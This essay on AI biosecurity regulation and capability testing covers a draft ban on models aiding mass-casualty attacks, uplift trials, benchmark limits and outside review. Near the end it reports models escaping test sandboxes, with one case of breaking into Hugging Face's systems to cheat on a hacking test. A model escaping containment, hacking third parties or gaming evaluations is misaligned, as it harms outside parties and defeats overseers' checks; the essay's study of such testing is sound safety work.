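Both arguments are right, but precision and verifiability are less alike than they imply. A ban on models that raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 20% would be precise, but nobody could verify compliance because nobody can measure that chance for a real attack. A ban on supplying apps meant to undress strangers in images is less precise but often easy to verify, because the seller advertises the purpose.

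Lawmakers can also set out the broad rule separately from the precise details. The EU's ban uses broad terms, and the Commission can revise its guidelines on them without amending the regulation. California's law pairs a stable definition of catastrophe with a compute figure that officials review every year. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise separates its broad ban from its detailed Schedules. This arrangement works only if people remember that the details do not limit the ban. Many officials seem to have forgotten this about the Schedules.

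### Redrafting the criterion for AI

The following rule is the author's own illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It adapts the general purpose criterion to AI models:

> No one may develop, supply or use an AI model that could materially help someone kill or seriously injure people, except for permitted purposes and only as long as the model's abilities, users and safeguards are consistent with those purposes.

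Permitted purposes would include research, medicine, industry, protection against the harm in question and other peaceful uses. The phrase "abilities, users and safeguards" would replace "types and quantities" in the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition.

The rule leaves open whether to judge a model by the developer's intent, by foreseeable misuse or by the severity of the possible harm. The table shows the result of each test on its own, using California's figure of 50 people for severity. The results depend on the assumptions that the vaccine model could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, that the toxin model finds poisons suited to killing one person at a time, and that the assistant can give expert help with a known weapon of mass destruction.

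| Model | Intent | Foreseeable misuse | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine-design model for vetted laboratories | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Toxin-finding model that one laboratory uses to develop antidotes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same toxin-finding model, built for an assassin | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| General assistant with effective filters | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
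| Open-weight release of the same assistant | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

A rule based only on severity would wrongly ban the vaccine model, because a pathogen can kill thousands, and wrongly allow the assassin's model, because an assassin kills one person at a time. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the second mistake by setting no minimum harm for people who intend to poison someone. A rule for AI could do the same and apply the threshold of 50 only where the developer means no harm.

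Intent is a good way to classify the specialised models. The two toxin-finding models could be identical copies that differ only in what the people who hold them plan to do. But intent is almost no help in classifying the assistant, because its developer wants to sell subscriptions whether or not the filters work.

Foreseeable misuse gives the most sensible answers in the table, though they depend on the conditions in its first column. The vaccine company's model would fail this test if the company stopped vetting its customers and put the model on a public website, because the model's purpose would be the same but its users would no longer fit it. The assistant would fail too if users could easily get past its filters. A regulator could check both by examining the customer list and trying to get past the filters, without having to prove what anyone intended.

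The test has a different problem with weak models. Someone could foreseeably misuse almost any chatbot to plan a poisoning, just as a poisoner could misuse a library. Without a minimum severity the rule would threaten every developer, so this is where the figure of 50 belongs. Two sentences could replace the original one:

> No one may develop, supply or use an AI model with the intention of unlawfully killing or injuring people. No one may supply an AI model that could foreseeably and materially help someone to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, unless its users and safeguards reliably prevent that help.

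The first sentence suits criminal law, since a person can know whether they are breaking it. The second depends on words such as "reliably", so given the need for fair notice raised in *Bond*, it would suit fines and orders to withdraw a model better than prison terms.

An open-weight release is the hardest case for the second sentence. The developer cannot choose the users, and people who download the model can remove its safeguards, so controls on access and use cannot reliably prevent misuse. The release must therefore be judged on the model's ability alone. A model that could not help with a mass-casualty attack would pass, but the capable assistant would fail, even though the same company could lawfully offer it through a website with filters. Supporters of open models would object that this favours large companies and keeps independent researchers from studying the strongest systems.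 The objection has force, and a lower limit than 50 would make the problem worse, but a developer that misjudges an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release.

Open-weight models can also become more dangerous after release, because other people train them further or connect them to better tools. The EU's ban addresses a similar problem by excluding results that require significant technical modification and by taking the method of release into account when corrections are required. The redrafted rule would need a similar provision, and under it developers should be judged by what was foreseeable on the day of release. Otherwise a model's legal status would depend on what strangers did with it years later, and nobody could safely publish one. People who turned a model into a weapon would still violate the first sentence of the rule.

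## Testing AI systems for harms not yet known

Any rule about an AI model's capabilities depends on someone finding out what they are. Developers and outside groups use four main kinds of test: sets of questions, longer tasks marked by experts, controlled trials with novices, and open-ended probing by specialists. Question sets are easy to repeat and mark, but they cover only dangers their writers already knew about. Specialists doing open-ended probing can look for anything, but their findings are harder to compare or check.

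### Question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test released in 2024, has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, already answered more than 80% of the biology questions correctly. That left little room to measure how much later models improved, so developers turned to harder tests.

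The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virus laboratories and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test-taker has to pick every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. Virologists averaged about 22%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, another recent model, scored 52%, tying for third among 13 models. On a similar test about human pathogens, experts scored 31% and all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%.

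Small differences between these scores mean little. Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT, and the two versions rank its models differently. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%. When every leading model easily beats the experts on a test, the test can still show that a weak model lacks knowledge, but it can no longer show which strong model is more dangerous.

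Some question sets also mix knowledge with willingness to answer, so they can miss what a model knows but refuses to say. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models with such questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. The laboratory could not rule out that most of them had reached its "yellow" warning zone.

### Tasks that experts mark

Longer tasks require a plan or a design, which experts grade. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams had 16 hours to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with a specialist in using language models. The task was defensive, so nobody had to design a weapon.

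Two of the teams had an expert in plant disease and the other three had a general microbiologist. The teams with experts scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams they were, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists using the model largely overcame their lack of expertise.

Every team used the model, so the exercise cannot show how much it contributed. The generalists might have come almost as close with ordinary tools. The main evidence against this is the opinion of seven of nine participants that the task was impossible without the model. Five teams are also too few to separate a small difference in skill from luck.

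*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a larger exercise that Anthropic ran for Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to save a great deal of time on reading and analysis without making the final plan workable.

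Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. He objects that the company has not made clear what score would have crossed it, and he doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

### Trials with novices

A controlled trial has the comparison group that these exercises lack. Such trials were still rare in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported one. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These are descriptive figures from very small groups. Two trials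 from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 100 people, found no significant uplift from older models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory study that Chan and colleagues describe, the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

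Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

AI users got further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

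Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to this trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice from chatbots was part of the reason novices struggled. This complicates the reading that novices mainly lacked practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

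The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The figure for the whole group is probably lower than 41%, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the trial is weak evidence about how much current models would help a novice.

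Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier to building weapons may create a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. His success shows that the barrier can fail, but not how often it does, because people who try and give up are rarely studied.

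Novices gain much more from AI on tasks they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. The written results therefore depend on ten people, too few to show much about how uplift varies from one novice to another.

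On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices using AI beat the experts. The comparison somewhat favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a trial with inexperienced users can underestimate how much a model can help someone who knows how to use it.

Results like these are easy to misread. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which nonexperts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% succeeded with AI, or 2.7 times as many. Writing a feasible protocol also doesn't show that someone could carry it out.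 Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work, because they measure different things.

### Open-ended probing by experts

Expert probing is the least restricted kind of test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a new example. Two leading experts in pandemic science used GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards and tried to draw out sensitive information about existing and new biological threats. They kept their prompts short and open-ended, like those of an attacker with no specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios.

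The test had no comparison group, and OpenAI published only the overall verdict because the details might point people towards dangerous ideas. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the judgment of two people. Short prompts were a sensible way to test whether the model would produce a dangerous idea for someone who did not know what to ask, but they show less about what an expert could get from it over several weeks.

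Anthropic's experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (no more help than a textbook) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it 0. The chemists may have tried different scenarios, prompted the model with different skill or applied different standards, but three ratings are too few to tell.

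The comments were more consistent than the chemists' scores. Specialists and generalists both found that the model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It also presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them, so it was more useful to people who knew enough to do so. These findings are the main evidence for Anthropic's judgment that the model can't replace the experts needed to develop a new weapon.

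### Why new harms are hard to test for

A test based on known agents may miss a new one. In an open-ended test, the model may design a new agent, but confirming that the agent is harmful would mean making it.

Anthropic uses an automated test of whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening. The program that scores the designs may accept some that would not work in a living cell and reject some that would. Checking this would require building the designs. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a working design.

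Evaluators can decide what to test for without naming a specific agent. In *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models* (2025), Pannu and colleagues argue that tests of models trained on biological data should prioritize abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as an outbreak that becomes a pandemic. They want developers to run these tests before release, and they draw on biologists' long experience of judging which research is too risky. An ability such as making a disease spread more easily is defined by its effect, so a test for it can cover organisms that nobody has made.

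CSIS offers a broader definition, which also suits chemistry and computing. An ability is dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The constraint might be money, skill, materials or access to a laboratory. The ability is significantly dangerous if weakening the constraint lets more people cause the harm, or lets people cause it much faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or with less chance of discovery.

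A model's high score on an easy step of an attack may matter less than modest help with a hard one. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the last. The attacker then has about a 3% chance of completing all five. A model that made the first four steps certain would raise that overall chance only to 5%. A model that helped only with the last step, raising the chance of completing it from 5% to 50%, would raise the overall chance to about 33%. CSIS wants evaluators to state which harm and which attacker they have in mind, what resources the attacker already has, which bottleneck the model weakens and what obstacles remain.

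The CSIS definition covers weapons that nobody has invented yet, but an evaluator has to know the pathway to a weapon to find its constraints. If a model discovered another route to the same harm that avoided the difficult fifth step, tests of whether the model can help with that step would miss the danger.

### Stand-ins, held-out results and component skills

The simplest way to avoid using a dangerous task in a test is to use a harmless stand-in, such as the virus in the trial by Hong and colleagues. OpenAI's latest example, which Turner describes, took place in a simulated laboratory, where the research group Sequitur asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results. The job would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance.

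Stand-ins can show whether a person or model can do a general kind of work, but they leave out difficulties specific to the dangerous version, such as obtaining the starting material, avoiding infection and spreading the agent. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, which most attackers don't have. OpenAI has not yet decided what level of result would be cause for concern. Testers also need some idea of what a new harm would be before they can choose a good stand-in for it.

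To test whether a model can make discoveries, testers can ask it to find a held-out result, meaning one that a few people already know but have not published. In an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not shared publicly. Because the sample is small, a model that judged 15 of the 21 correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 89%.

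Anthropic has a task that uses unpublished data and allows a good comparison with people. The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied measurements of RNA sequences without explaining what they meant. The task is to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had already given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, with a limit of two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. It predicted scores better than 90% of the people and designed sequences better than at least three quarters of them, and its best prediction attempt beat every person. Anthropic calls the task a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences.

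Whoever sets a held-out test has already chosen a question that has an answer and knows how to mark it, but a person trying to invent a weapon has to find the question first. These tests also become less useful once someone publishes the results, because later models may learn them in training.

OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench comes closer to testing open-ended invention. Models must develop new methods for making predictions in biology, and the benchmark scores their accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. That is plausible, but a model might be good at inventing statistical methods and poor at inventing weapons, or the reverse.

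Evaluators also test component skills. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether models can recreate specialised software from limited public information.

Tests of individual skills do not show whether anyone can combine them, or recover when something fails late in a long project. Chan and colleagues want future studies to separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. This would help locate a bottleneck, but only among skills that someone had thought to test.

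### What a run of failures proves

A developer may report that a model failed every time testers asked it to do something dangerous. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of trials. If the chance of success on each trial is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 300 in about 5% of such tests.

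A success rate of 1% is low for a single attempt, but 1,000 attempts would produce about ten successes on average, and the chance of no successes would be about 1 in 23,000.

| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Almost certain |
| 300 | About 1% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 63% |
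| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 10% |

These figures assume the trials are independent. Suppose the testers ask 30 questions ten times each, and the model gives essentially the same answer each time a question is repeated. They have run 300 trials but learned little more than they would have from 30, so the upper bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

The figures also apply only to the kinds of task the testers sampled. If all 300 trials concerned known nerve agents, they support no estimate for a new toxin or a new way to attack a water supply. The model could succeed at one of those tasks every time without changing the result for nerve agents. More trials of the same kind would tighten the bound for nerve agents but would not extend it to other threats.

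An attacker also has to recognise a success. Someone who generates 1,000 programs for breaking into a computer can run them to see which work, but someone with 1,000 designs for a poison has to make and test them. A low success rate is therefore more worrying for hacking than for chemistry, unless automated laboratories make testing much cheaper.

### Who can look beyond the planned tests

A fixed set of tests is much like the OPCW's sampling for scheduled chemicals, because a clean result means only that the testers did not find what they were looking for. A challenge inspection can start from a suspicion about any chemical. Similarly, if dangerous AI is defined broadly, testers need to be free to set aside their planned questions when a model does something odd.

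Testers sometimes find behavior they were not measuring. One of Anthropic's outside testing partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. OpenAI disclosed a much worse case on 21 July 2026. According to CSIS, models taking an internal hacking test found a route to the internet, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

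The Hugging Face incident is also a reason to limit free exploration. A tester who gives a capable model room to do something unexpected needs very good containment, and CSIS argues that tests should not try to reproduce real conditions perfectly. But testers can still ask a model anything while restricting where it can act, much as inspectors at a chemical plant can take any sample they like while following the safety rules.

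For now, developers mostly decide who gets this kind of access. Their own staff can test every version of a model, including those without safeguards, and Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. Developers also invite outside groups such as METR and SecureBio to test models. AISI assesses chemical and biological risks and shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, so it may know things that the public does not.

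Testers without special access can use the commercial version of a model, but when it refuses a question, they cannot tell whether it could have answered. They can test open-weight models for anything they like, but most of the strongest models are closed.

The EU has a power somewhat like a challenge inspection. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's information is inadequate, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The office can go beyond the tests that the developer chose, but it will need skilled staff and secure computers to do much of this.

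Outside reviewers have usually had to work with evidence that the developer selected. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence such as internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public material.

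METR published two versions of this review because it expected Anthropic to change the report. METR (2026) recommends the original version, which assesses the report as METR first received it. Publishing the original version is useful because readers could not otherwise tell how good the developer's evidence was before anyone questioned it.

The evidence on chemical and biological weapons seems to have had less independent checking. Outside experts helped with some tests of Mythos 5.1, and Dyno graded the RNA task, but Anthropic's system card describes no independent assessment of the conclusion about novel weapons. Reviewers who later read the public evidence agreed with that conclusion but objected to the lack of outside verification.

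Developers could make outside reviews more informative by stating in advance what result would cross a threshold and by letting the reviewers choose some of the tests. The reviewers could keep those tests secret until the model was finished, so that nobody could train it to pass them.
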